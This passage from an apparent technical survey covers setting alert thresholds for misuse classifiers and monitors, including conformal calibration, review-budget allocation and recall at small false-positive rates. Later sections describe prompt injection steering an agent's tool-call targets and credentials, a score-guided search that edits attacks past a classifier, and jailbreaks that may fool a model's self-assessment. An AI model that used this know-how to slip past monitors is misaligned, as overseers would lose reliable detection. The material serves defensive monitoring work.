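Dunn and colleagues propose drawing one message at random from each user and calibrating on those. These messages are exchangeable with one drawn from a new user, so the ordinary proof applies. However, most of the data go unused, and the threshold depends on which messages are drawn. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the p-values makes the result more stable, but Dunn and colleagues could prove only that the error rate then stays below twice the target.

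Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, removed that factor of two for users who are exchangeable with one another, including in how many messages they send. They also proposed a method that uses every message, hierarchical conformal prediction. With *K* users in the calibration set, each user gets a total weight of 1/(*K* + 1), split equally among that user's messages. The remaining 1/(*K* + 1) stands in for the new user, whose score might be higher than any seen so far. The threshold is the lowest score for which

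(total weight of messages above the threshold) + 1/(*K* + 1) ≤ *a*.

With one message per user, this is the ordinary conformal threshold. The chance of an alert on a message from a new user is at most *a* and, if no two users share a score, at least *a* − 2/(*K* + 1). Both limits depend on the number of users, not the number of messages. For a budget of 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 users to set any threshold and about 20,000 to guarantee that it uses at least 90% of the budget.

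In simulations with 50 calibration groups of five observations and a target error rate of 20%, Lee and colleagues measured error rates of 18.7% for their method and 19.5% for one draw per group. The rate for one draw per group varied nearly twice as much between trials. A simpler method averages the groups' score distributions without reserving weight for the new group. Its error rate was 20.5%, rising to 23.4% with only ten groups of two. Omitting the reserved weight matters more at small budgets. Lee and colleagues prove that the omission raises the cap by (1 − *a*)/(*K* + 1), so with 1,000 users a cap of 0.1% becomes nearly 0.2%.

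Weighting users equally protects a new user, but reviewers' workload depends on total messages. Suppose one application sends 30% of all traffic and the classifier flags 1% of its messages. Those alerts alone are 0.3% of traffic, three times a budget of 0.1%, but the application barely moves the threshold because it counts as one user among 1,000. The operator could calibrate a separate threshold on that application's past traffic, which Dunn and colleagues treat as a separate and easier problem. Another option is to count alerts by user and calibrate on each user's highest score in a day. Each user then contributes one case, and the budget caps the share of users who raise an alert that day.

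Counting conversations or users instead of messages leaves fewer calibration cases. At 3.5 messages per conversation, 100,000 messages make about 28,600 conversations, and if 2,000 people wrote them, counting by user leaves only 2,000 cases.

### How far a single calibration set can miss

The marginal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but the operator draws only one and may keep the resulting threshold for weeks. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the guarantee fixes only the mean of the distribution of true rates, while the tail determines how often a calibration set gives a bad threshold.

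That distribution has an exact form when scores are continuous and cases independent. Replace each calibration score with the share of all traffic that scores above it. These shares behave like *n* random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest of the scores, so its share is the (*n* + 1 − *k*)-th lowest of the random numbers, and this share is the true alert rate. Its distribution is a standard one,

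true alert rate ~ Beta(*n* + 1 − *k*, *k*),

with a mean of (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1). As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows, the standard deviation is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/(*n* + 2)) when (*n* + 1)*a* is a whole number.

With 9,999 calibration scores and a budget of 0.1%, the true alert rate follows a Beta(10, 9,990) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 0.1%, but 90% of calibration sets give a rate between about 0.054% and 0.157%, and about 46% give a rate above the budget. On 10 million conversations a day, that range is 5,400 to 15,700 alerts. Chance variation from one day to the next has a standard deviation of only about 100 alerts.

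*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) combines the two sources of variation in one formula, the beta-binomial distribution, for the rate seen on a finite set of new cases. Daily variation averages out over time, but the calibration error stays the same until the operator recalibrates. A steady 14,000 alerts a day from this threshold would therefore not be evidence that traffic had changed.

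The standard deviation of the calibration error, relative to the budget, is about 1/√(*a*(*n* + 1)). In the example, *a*(*n* + 1) is 10, so the standard deviation is 32% of the budget. Reducing it to 10% takes 100,000 cases, and reducing it to 1% takes 10 million. An operator who wants to cap the total alert rate of a classifier that needs little compute can score a whole day's traffic without labels, which nearly eliminates the problem. The problem remains for classifiers that need a lot of compute, for new or small products, for false-positive rates that require confirmed harmless cases, and for traffic where a few users send most of the messages. Applying the divisor of 5.9 from above raises the 32% to roughly 77%.

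*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a general upper bound of exp(−2*nD*²) on the chance that the true rate exceeds the budget by more than a margin *D*. This bound is too loose to be useful for budgets this small, so the exact Beta distribution is needed. In the example, the bound on the chance of a true rate above 0.2% is 98%, while the Beta distribution gives a probability of about 0.5%.

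### Buying confidence

An operator who can't accept a 46% chance of exceeding the budget can choose a higher threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, work out how much higher. They simulated 1,000 data sets and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless cases in the data lay above it. About half of the thresholds had true false-positive rates over 5%, and cross-validation did no better. They instead choose the lowest calibration score for which the chance of exceeding the budget is at most *d*. This gives the high-confidence guarantee that the false-positive rate stays within the budget for all but a share *d* of calibration sets.

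For a budget of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the exact distribution gives these results:

| Calibration cases | Scores above the conformal threshold | Scores above the 95% threshold | Average true rate of the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 1 | 0 | 0.033% |
| 9,999 | 9 | 4 | 0.050% |
| 99,999 | 99 | 83 | 0.084% |
| 999,999 | 999 | 947 | 0.095% |

With 9,999 cases, confidence costs half the budget on average, and some recall with it. With a million, it costs about 5%.

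Exchangeability alone is enough for the marginal cap but not for the high-confidence guarantee, as Gao and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* both stress. If every calibration message and the new one come from a single user picked at random, the messages may well be exchangeable and the threshold may suit that user very well, but no number of those messages would make it reliable for everyone else. For the high-confidence guarantee, *n* therefore has to count independent cases.

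The smallest usable calibration set is one in which the highest score serves as the threshold. That threshold exceeds the budget only if none of the *n* scores falls in the top share *a* of traffic, which has a probability of (1 − *a*)^*n*. For this to be at most *d*,

*n* ≥ log(*d*) / log(1 − *a*).

The marginal guarantee needs only 1/*a* − 1 cases, because its smallest p-value is 1/(*n* + 1).

| Budget | Minimum for the marginal guarantee | Minimum at 95% confidence | Minimum at 99% confidence |
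|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Being 95% confident that a threshold stays within budget requires about three times as many calibration cases as the marginal guarantee. With 999 cases, the marginal minimum for a budget of 0.1%, about 37% of calibration sets produce a threshold that flags more than 0.1% of traffic, and 5% produce one that flags more than 0.3%. An operator with many categories has reason to use the 99% column, since one threshold in 20 may exceed its budget if each is set at 95% confidence.

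These minimums guarantee nothing about recall. With the minimum number of calibration cases, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so one strange harmless conversation, or one harmful conversation that nobody noticed, can set it above the scores of most misuse.

### When a category has too few cases

Tong and colleagues say that an operator who can't get more data has to accept a larger budget or less confidence. With 300 independent harmless cases, the operator can set a false-positive budget of 1% with 95% confidence, but a budget of 0.1% with only 26% confidence.

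Often the operator is short only of confirmed harmless cases and can calibrate on unlabelled traffic instead. If the classifier works, this also keeps the false-positive rate within the budget.

Another option is pooling. *pintervals* (2026), a software package for prediction intervals, describes a method that merges groups with similar score distributions and calibrates each merged cluster as one. The guarantee then holds for the cluster as a whole, and the error for any single group depends on how similar the groups are. Pooling could suit one classifier that serves several small products or languages, but not separate misuse classifiers, because their scores are not comparable. At a budget of 0.1%, the groups also have to be similar among their very highest scores, where a small group has almost no data. Fitting a smooth curve to the upper tail and extrapolating has the same problem, because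 it replaces the missing cases with an assumption about the distribution's shape.

The operator can also decline to set a threshold. In one part of an audit of activation monitors, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% budget or the 29 needed for 10%. The rule therefore set the threshold to infinity, and Gao reported this as an abstention instead of a false-positive rate of zero. A deployed classifier with an infinite threshold raises no alerts. Until the operator has enough cases, reviewers can read a fixed number of the highest-scoring conversations each day. This limits their workload without calibration, but the review comes too late to block an answer.

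## How should a total budget be divided among categories?

An operator with twenty misuse classifiers and one review team has a single total to respect and twenty thresholds to set. Separate caps add up. If the classifiers flag at most the shares *a*₁, *a*₂, ..., *a*₂₀ of all traffic, then

share of traffic with at least one alert ≤ *a*₁ + *a*₂ + ... + *a*₂₀,

because the sum counts every flagged conversation at least once. Twenty categories at 0.05% each therefore flag at most 1% of traffic between them, however their alerts overlap. Averages add in the same way, so the marginal guarantee carries over from the single thresholds to the total.

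### What overlap leaves unused

A conversation that sets off three classifiers counts three times in the sum but only once in the total. In the example, the total could be anywhere between 0.05% and 1%. Classifiers rarely overlap by chance at budgets this small, so twenty independent ones would flag 0.995% of traffic. The total falls well below the sum only when classifiers tend to flag the same unusual conversations.

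At larger budgets, even independent detectors often flag the same traffic. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested seven fraud detectors on payments by AI agents. With each detector set to flag 10% of clean traffic, the seven together sent 47% of it to review. The caps add up to 70%, and independent detectors would have flagged 52%.

If the twenty misuse classifiers together flag only 0.6% of traffic, two fifths of the 1% budget goes unused. The operator can use the remainder by calibrating the classifiers as one combined rule. One way is to convert each score to a conformal p-value, divide it by that category's intended share of the budget, and keep the smallest result as the conversation's combined score. The operator then uses a second calibration set to choose a conformal threshold for the combined score. Because each conversation has one score, the cap on the total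 flag rate follows directly from the rank argument. The flag rates of individual categories can still change, so a category that needs its own cap still needs its own threshold.

Srivastava and Paul also calibrated a combined score. With a review budget of 10%, their system flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of clean sessions in three replications. With a blocking budget of 1%, it blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of clean sessions, exceeding the budget in two of the three. So many clean sessions shared the highest score that the only stricter threshold would have blocked nothing.

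A cruder combined rule uses the highest raw score across categories. Ovalle and colleagues did this with their 14 category scores, using one cut-off that flagged at most 5% of safe requests. It caught 88.3% of the harmful requests about coercive control but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. Harder test cases may explain some of that gap. But with a single cut-off on raw scores, each category's share of the budget depends on the scale of its scores rather than on a deliberate choice.

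Whether the slack exists depends on who reads the alerts. Three alerts on a conversation need only one reading if a single reviewer checks it for every kind of misuse, but three if a different specialist team reads it for each alert. A system can also avoid double counting by checking the categories in a fixed order and counting each case only against the first filter that stops it. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets thresholds for such a sequence, keeping each filter's expected loss within its budget while minimising a further loss on the outputs that pass every filter.

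### Confidence in every cap at once

The high-confidence guarantee needs a correction to cover several categories at once. If an operator sets twenty thresholds at 95% confidence, each has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its budget. With independent calibration sets, the chance that at least one exceeds its budget could be as high as 64%. Gao warns that the bound for one threshold does not hold jointly across several groups.

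The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted failure probability *d* by the number of categories *K*. The chances of failure then add up to at most *d*, whether or not the calibration sets are independent. The smallest usable calibration set becomes

*n* ≥ log(*d*/*K*) / log(1 − *a*).

For a budget of 0.1% and *d* = 5%, going from one category to twenty raises the minimum from 2,995 cases to 5,989. A hundred categories would need 7,598, because the minimum grows only with the logarithm of *K*. If the budgets cap alert rates, one random sample of traffic can serve all the classifiers, so the operator doesn't need a separate 5,989 cases for each.

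An operator who cares only about the total needs far fewer cases. Twenty caps of 0.05%, all holding at once with 95% confidence, require at least 11,980 cases. A single threshold on the combined score, with a cap of 1% at the same confidence, requires at least 299. A system that has to catch much misuse needs more than these minimums.

### A forerunner in network security

Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) faced the same problem with many more classifiers in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*. They monitored simulated network traffic with two anomaly detectors for each of 1,246 internal addresses, one modelling the ports the address used and the other its ratio of data sent to data received. All 2,492 detectors updated their models with every observation, so nobody could have tuned the thresholds by hand.

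Bridges and colleagues use p-values to put the detectors on a common scale. A detector's p-value for an event is the total probability, under that detector's own model, of all events no more likely than that event. If the detectors produce *N* scores a minute and the operators can inspect *M* alerts a minute, the threshold is *M*/*N*. When the models are right, each score raises an alert with probability at most *M*/*N*, so the expected number of alerts is at most *M* a minute.

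The detectors produced 1,565,596 scores in 337 minutes, or about 4,650 a minute. For a budget of one alert a minute, the threshold was therefore 0.000215, and the system raised 0.64 alerts a minute. The usual thresholds of 0.003 and 0.02 gave about 14 and 50 alerts a minute. Bridges and colleagues also tried recalculating the threshold every minute from the latest data rate. This averaged 0.43 alerts a minute but still produced nearly 50 when an attacker began scanning the network.

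That burst did not break the guarantee, which limits only the average. When the threshold follows the data rate, an attacker can push it towards zero by flooding the network with traffic. Bridges and colleagues suggest using a separate detector, running at a fixed rate, to watch for floods. Recall also fell sharply under the small budget, from 7.6% of attack records flagged at a threshold of 0.003 to 0.4% at the fixed threshold for one alert a minute.

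Their p-values depend on a fitted probability model, whereas conformal p-values depend on ranks in past data. In a test on real office traffic, the detector assumed a normal distribution and ignored the most unusual 15% of past observations when fitting it. A threshold that should have raised two alerts raised more than 60. Ranks avoid this kind of misfit as long as new traffic resembles the calibration traffic.

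Using one threshold for every p-value also divides the alert budget among detectors in proportion to the number of scores each produces, regardless of the severity of the attacks each is meant to detect.

### Where the next minute of review should go

To take severity into account, the operator needs three things for each category: a severity weight *w*, the minutes *m* of review time it receives, and a detection curve *C*(*m*), the number of harmful cases caught in that time. The aim is to choose the minutes so that

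*w*₁*C*₁(*m*₁) + *w*₂*C*₂(*m*₂) + ...

is as large as possible while the minutes add up to the time available.

Review time is best divided so that the last minute spent on each category that receives any time catches the same amount of misuse, weighted by severity. If the last minute on fraud caught less by this measure than one more minute on biological weapons would, moving that minute would raise the total. A category gets no time if even its first minute would catch less than the last minute spent on each of the others.

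An alert at the threshold takes a certain number of minutes to review and has a certain chance of being harmful. The quantity to equalise is therefore

severity × share of harmful cases just above the threshold / minutes per alert.

Average precision is a poor substitute for precision near the threshold, where reviewers would spend any extra time. Half of a classifier's alerts may be correct overall while only one in a hundred is correct near the threshold.

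The rule assumes concave detection curves, meaning that each extra minute catches no more than the minute before. A classifier that ranks cases well has such a curve if reviewers start with the highest scores. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, their classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests when allowed to flag 5% of safe ones, and allowing another 5% added only 10 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on responses, the first 5% caught 31.0% and the next 5% added 47.6 points. Ovalle and colleagues kept tied scores together, so at the stricter threshold the model may have flagged well under 5% of safe responses. With a curve like this, a division can be poor even if the last minute spent on each category brings the same return, so the operator has to compare whole allocations.

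#### A worked example

The figures in this example are purely illustrative. A team has 4,000 minutes a day for two categories, and each detection curve has the form

*C*(*m*) = *H* × *m* / (*m* + *h*),

where *H* is the number of harmful cases a day and *h* is the review time that catches half of them.

| | Fraud | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases a day (*H*) | 100 | 1 |
| Minutes that catch half (*h*) | 400 | 1,600 |
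| Severity weight (*w*) | 1 | 100 |

One more minute adds *Hh*/(*m* + *h*)² caught cases. If we multiply this by each category's weight and set the two results equal, we get 1,600 minutes for fraud and 2,400 for biological weapons. At that split, the last minute in each category adds 0.01 to the weighted catch.

| Division | Minutes, fraud | Minutes, biological | Fraud caught a day | Biological caught a day | Weighted catch at weight 100 |
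|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 2,000 | 2,000 | 83.3 | 0.56 | 138.9 |
| Rule with weight 100 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 80.0 | 0.60 | 140.0 |
| At least 3,000 minutes for biological | 1,000 | 3,000 | 71.4 | 0.65 | 136.6 |
| Rule with weight 1,000 | 419 | 3,581 | 51.2 | 0.69 | 120.3 |

Dividing the time equally loses less than 1% of the weighted catch, because the total changes slowly near its maximum. The severity weight matters much more. If the operator makes the weight on a biological case ten times larger, the rule moves almost 1,200 minutes, which catches one more biological case every 11 days but about 29 fewer fraud cases a day.

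#### Why rare categories defeat the rule

The rule also needs an estimate of how common each kind of misuse is. If there were only one biological case every ten days, the rule would cut that category's time from 2,400 minutes to 725. Few operators could rule out an error of that size. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) reports violation rates as low as one in 100,000 for some kinds of banned content. At that rate, people would have to label 500,000 randomly chosen items to find about five violations, and a count of five is consistent with a true average anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 in a sample that size.

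The slope of the detection curve is harder still to estimate. A curve drawn from five known cases rises in at most five steps. Between steps, extra review time appears to catch nothing, so the rule can take time away from a category just because none of its few known cases lies near the threshold. Benchmarks help only a little, since they measure how well a classifier ranks chosen examples, not how often such cases occur in traffic. Even the test set of Ovalle and colleagues, built to cover all 14 categories, has only 87 to 157 harmful requests in each.

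*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes social media review queues that order posts by predicted views, predicted severity and review time. Views give a rough measure of how many people a post will harm. A private conversation with a language model has no audience to count, so the severity weight depends more on judgement.

### Equal shares and guaranteed minimums

Equal budgets need no estimates of prevalence, severity or detection curves, so they are a sensible default when the operator knows little and the categories are similarly important. They waste reviewers' time when one classifier catches nearly all the misuse it can within a tenth of its share while another would catch much more with a larger share. Operators also have to decide whether to equalize the number of alerts or the review time, since reviews take longer in some categories than in others.

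A guaranteed minimum for each category stops a poor estimate from leaving a catastrophic category with almost no review. It also keeps producing the labelled cases needed to improve the estimate. Attackers are another reason to have a minimum, because the allocation rule treats misuse as fixed, but people can move to whichever category gets the least attention. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models the choice of audit thresholds as a game against such an adversary, and its solution has the auditor randomise. Its method tries every combination of thresholds to find the best, which becomes infeasible with many alert types.

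With a model, an operator can calculate the tradeoff a minimum creates. In the example, guaranteeing 3,000 minutes to biological weapons catches 8.6 fewer fraud cases a day and one more biological case about every 19 days. The last of those minutes is justified only if catching one biological case matters at least as much as catching 270 fraud cases. An operator who thinks that ratio is too high should lower the minimum.

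A budget can guarantee minimums for categories and divide the rest flexibly. *Robust and fair work allocation* (2022) studies how to assign content reviewers to categories whose workload varies. Its plans first cover the predicted demand in every category, then spread spare capacity fairly, because different people care about different categories. For misuse alerts, a similar plan would reserve review time for catastrophic categories and divide the rest equally, or by the allocation rule where the estimates are good enough.

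### Why one total cap does not protect a rare category

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows what a single cap can hide. The paper covers tool calls, the structured commands with which an LLM agent sends an email or makes a payment. Each field in a call has a role. Text from a web page may influence the body of an email ("content"), but it should not determine the recipient or account ("target") or the password ("credential"). A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes.

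The detector gives a field a higher score the more it resembles the untrusted text and the less it resembles the user's request. The system allows fields that score at or below a threshold. The budget limits missed attacks by capping the share of fields that are both violated and allowed. It does not cap the number of alerts, which can be as high as needed to stay within the budget.

Let *p* be the share of all fields that have a given role, and *V* the rate of allowed violations within that role. The role contributes *p* × *V* to the overall rate. If the overall rate is at most *a*, then

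*V* ≤ *a*/*p*,

and *V* reaches this limit when all the violations fall on that role. Targets make up about 12% of fields, so an overall cap of 1% allows a violation rate of about 8% among targets. To guarantee 1% for targets, the overall cap has to shrink to *a* × *p*, or 0.12%.

No method that uses only the overall figures can avoid this. Suppose two collections of tool calls have identical scores and totals, but every violation affects a target in the first and the content of a message in the second. A system that uses only the totals will treat both collections the same way, so to protect targets in the first, it must be just as strict in the second, where no targets are at risk.

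If requests about biological weapons make up less than 5% of misuse, a system could miss all of them and still catch 95% of misuse. It could also meet an overall cap on false positives while having a high false positive rate for a small group of users.

#### Separate thresholds for each role

Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each role. They use the same rule as the CRC Monitor of Schirmer and colleagues, but count allowed violations instead of false alarms. Targets had 145 to 531 calibration fields, depending on the model, which was enough for a 1% budget. Credentials had at most 22, and some calibration sets contained none, so they pooled credentials with targets and commands. A 1% guarantee for the pool doesn't guarantee 1% for credentials, which could still account for most of the violations. A separate 1% guarantee for credentials at 95% confidence would take about 300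 fields, and all six models together had only about 91.

They divide the failure probability equally among the groups, as in the Bonferroni correction above, so that the guarantees hold for all groups at once. An unequal division tuned on separate data did no better.

The tests used recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025 and two collections of attacks on agents. On one collection, with GPT-4o and an overall budget of 10%, the single cap allowed violations in 10.5% of target fields, while separate thresholds allowed none. On the other, with GPT-4o-mini, the single cap kept overall violations to 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

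Separate thresholds blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields, compared with 16.4% under the overall cap. They also lowered the share of tasks agents completed, from 35.1% without any defence to 9.9% if the system rejected every flagged call, or 25.2% if it restored flagged fields to trusted values. These completion rates come from replaying old runs, which cannot show whether an agent would have found another way to finish the task.

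#### Results as conditions changed

Rahman and colleagues then kept the thresholds fixed and changed the attacks or the model. With a 2% budget for targets, separate conformal thresholds met the budget in all eight new conditions, across 20 random splits of the data. A single conformal threshold met it 57.5% of the time. Separate thresholds set without the conformal correction also met it every time, so the robustness came from separating the roles. Strictness probably helped too, since thresholds that stop nearly a third of harmless fields leave a wide margin for error.

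After recalibration on the new conditions, separate thresholds met the budget 97.5% of the time with the conformal correction and 89.4% without it. Another 24 tests came from holding out each of four sets of tools in turn for six models. Separate conformal thresholds passed all 24 but stopped 42.2% of harmless fields. Separate thresholds without the correction passed 19, and a single conformal threshold passed 12.

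Another experiment added increasing noise to the detector's scores over nine stages. Violations rose from 1.7% to 5.7% under a single fixed threshold. They averaged between 0.5% and 1.0% with a fixed threshold for each role, and recalibrating at every stage kept them between 0.1% and 0.5%. In an analysis by the size of the shift, violations under the fixed role thresholds exceeded 2% once the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event) reached about 0.41. Rahman and colleagues suggest using this distance to decide when to recalibrate, but its correlation with violations under the fixed role thresholds was only 0.10.

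Recalibration could not make up for a poor detector. When attackers avoided copying their text word for word, the detector ranked violated targets worse than chance. Recalibrated thresholds still kept violations to 0.04%, but only by stopping 84% of harmless fields.

All these rates come from data in which 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack. Where attacks are rare, a classifier can miss most of them and still easily meet a cap on violations among all fields. Calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this problem.

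### Capping the share of alerts that are false

An operator could instead limit how much of the reviewers' time goes to false alerts. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alerts that are false, with a batch that raises no alerts counting as zero. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure caps this rate for a batch of *m* cases. It sorts their p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest *k* for which

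*k*-th lowest p-value ≤ *q* × *k*/*m*,

where *q* is the largest acceptable share. It then flags the *k* cases with the lowest p-values.

Conformal p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another, because one unusually high calibration score raises many of them together. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the false discovery rate is at most *q* times the share of harmless cases in the batch, provided the harmless cases are independent of one another and of the calibration set. This guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

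This cap is suitable when each alert starts a costly investigation and the number of investigations can vary. A fixed review team needs a cap on volume instead, because under this cap the number of alerts rises and falls with the amount of detectable misuse. However, a volume cap allows most alerts to be false.

Rare misuse creates a further difficulty. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, point out that a conformal p-value can never fall below 1/(*n* + 1), so the procedure can flag *k* cases only if

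1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *q* × *k*/*m*.

With 1,000 calibration cases, a batch of 1,000 and *q* = 10%, *k* must be at least 10. Even a perfect classifier finds on average only 3.1% of the anomalies if the batch contains five, but it finds all of them if the batch contains ten. Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values, whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets. If that share is 90%, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so *k* must be at least 46.

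Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and the operator wants at least half the alerts to be correct. With 9,999 calibration cases, the procedure must flag at least 2,000 conversations or none. It flags some only if at least 2,000 score above every calibration case, or at least 4,000 above all but one, or at least 6,000 above all but two, and so on. On average, only about 1,000 harmless conversations score above every calibration case and about 2,000 above all but one, plus at most 100 harmful ones, so the procedure usually flags nothing. But in about one calibration set in five, the highest calibration scores are low enough that it flags 2,000 or more, at least 95% of them harmless. The share of false alerts, averaged over calibration sets, still meets the 50% cap. To flag 160 conversations, half of them harmful, the operator would need at least 124,999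 calibration cases and a classifier that ranks the harmful ones above nearly all harmless traffic.

Caps on the share of alerts that are false do not combine across categories the way caps on alert volume do. Suppose an operator runs the procedure separately for twenty categories with *q* = 5%, on a day without any misuse. Each run has up to a 5% chance of raising alerts. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one alert can reach 64%, and every alert that day is false. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can decide about any one conversation, so it cannot be used to block answers while users wait for them.

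## What does a capped alert rate say about the misuse that is caught?

A cap on the alert rate does not guarantee any level of recall. The service in the first example has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and an alert budget of 0.1%. Its 10,000 daily alerts could stay within the cap and include all 100 harmful conversations, or none if the classifier ranked all misuse below all harmless traffic. Random scores would also keep to the budget, but would catch only about one harmful conversation every ten days. The operator therefore has to measure recall separately, at the threshold in use.

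### A good ranking can fail at a small budget

Developers often compare classifiers by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it is the average recall over all false-positive rates, which equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

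With a false-positive budget of 0.1%, only the first thousandth of the ROC curve matters, and it contributes at most 0.001 to the area under the curve (AUROC). Suppose one classifier scores all misuse just below the top 0.1% of harmless traffic. Its AUROC is 0.999, but it catches no misuse within the budget. A second classifier scores half of the misuse above all harmless traffic and the other half at random. It catches about half of the misuse within the same budget, even though its AUROC is only 0.75.

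Less contrived classifiers show the same effect. If harmful and harmless scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC determines recall at every false-positive budget:

| AUROC | Recall at 5% | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 67% | 41% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | over 99% | 98% | 90% |

Detection can be worse with real scores. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested classifiers that screen web requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more careful check. One of them, Cloudflare's Clef-flash, had an AUROC of 0.93 on the three largest families of attacks. It caught 70% to 76% of each family at a 5% budget but only 8% to 10% at 0.1%.

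Some researchers measure the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 10%. This helps in choosing a monitor, but two monitors with the same area can still catch different shares of misuse at a given false-positive rate. When Alfano and colleagues tested cyber-misuse monitors, the LLMs GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 tied on this measure for whole traces. At the 1% false-positive setting, GLM caught 73% of harmful traces and Kimi caught 65%, but at the 5% setting Kimi was slightly ahead.

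Recall figures are comparable only at similar false-positive rates on the same traffic. On a separate set of single requests, with thresholds carried over from the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 52.7% and flagged 0.13%. DeepSeek did better on the partial-area measure.

An operator should therefore choose the classifier with the highest recall at the intended budget, and needs many harmless requests to identify it. Kisielewicz and colleagues used 10,000 harmless calibration requests for each of their main tests. With that many, the threshold for a 0.1% budget would have depended on only the ten highest scores, so for that budget they scored all 73,491 available requests.

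### What a tighter budget costs

Kisielewicz and colleagues inserted public attack strings into real browsing requests. They withheld one family of attacks at a time from training and threshold setting to imitate an attack the operator had not seen. The table shows how recall on three withheld families fell when they tightened the false-positive budget from 5% to 0.1%.

| Classifier | Cross-site scripting | Path traversal | Command execution |
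|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% → 86% | 99% → 82% | 98% → 88% |
| Clef | 100% → 78% | 98% → 68% | 98% → 84% |
| Clef-flash | 70% → 10% | 76% → 10% | 74% → 8% |
| ModernBERT | 95% → 68% | 81% → 6% | 98% → 94% |
| OWASP rules | 100% → 96% | 86% → 49% | 95% → 46% |

Jev, Clef and Clef-flash are commercial models that take a yes-or-no question about a request and return a probability. ModernBERT is a small language model that the researchers trained on the other attack families, and the OWASP rules are a public set of hand-written patterns. At 5%, Jev, Clef and the rules seem to perform about equally well on cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page. At 0.1%, the rules catch the most cross-site scripting, but only about half as many command-execution attacks as Jev does.

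ModernBERT lost 4 points on command execution and 75 on path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. The run in the table was the best of ten on path traversal at the 5% budget, and the worst caught 50%. When ModernBERT had trained on path traversal, it caught 99.8% at that budget. High recall on known misuse is therefore poor evidence that a classifier will catch new kinds. The commercial models may have an advantage here, since their undisclosed training data could include these public attacks. Web requests are much shorter and more uniform than conversations with a language model, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over.

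A tight budget also makes evasion easier, because the threshold is higher and an attacker has to lower the score by less. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran a search that edited attacks while watching Jev's scores. Within 300 queries, it got 43% of the attacks that Jev had caught past the 5% threshold. At 1% it got 71% through, and at 0.1% it got all of them through. Jev's output varies between calls, and it flagged the requests that had passed the 5% threshold in 60% of repeat calls. Still, recall on a fixed collection of attacks overstates recall against someone who can see the scores.

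Alfano and colleagues' probe lost less recall, dropping from 94.1% to 80.2% on harmful traces when moved from the 5% to the 1% setting. Its harmless test traces were harder to classify than much ordinary traffic. The 1% threshold flagged only three of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, or 0.09%. On traffic like that, an operator with an alert budget of 0.1% might not need a stricter threshold.

### What counts as caught

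Any recall figure depends on who decided which cases were harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached this assessment. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

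At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both miss does not lower them. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 70% of all misuse and never raises a false alert. Self-assessment would then catch between 55% and 85% of all misuse, depending on how much of the remaining 30% it finds. If the stronger classifier's flags are also used to define false positives, any misuse that only self-assessment finds raises its measured false-positive rate.

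Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But O'Shei (2026) warns in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt clever enough to mislead Claude may also mislead its assessment. The rate on successful jailbreaks, where the operator most needs the alert, could therefore be much lower than the 78% average. A small separate classifier picks up less of the context, but the user has not spent the conversation trying to get around it.

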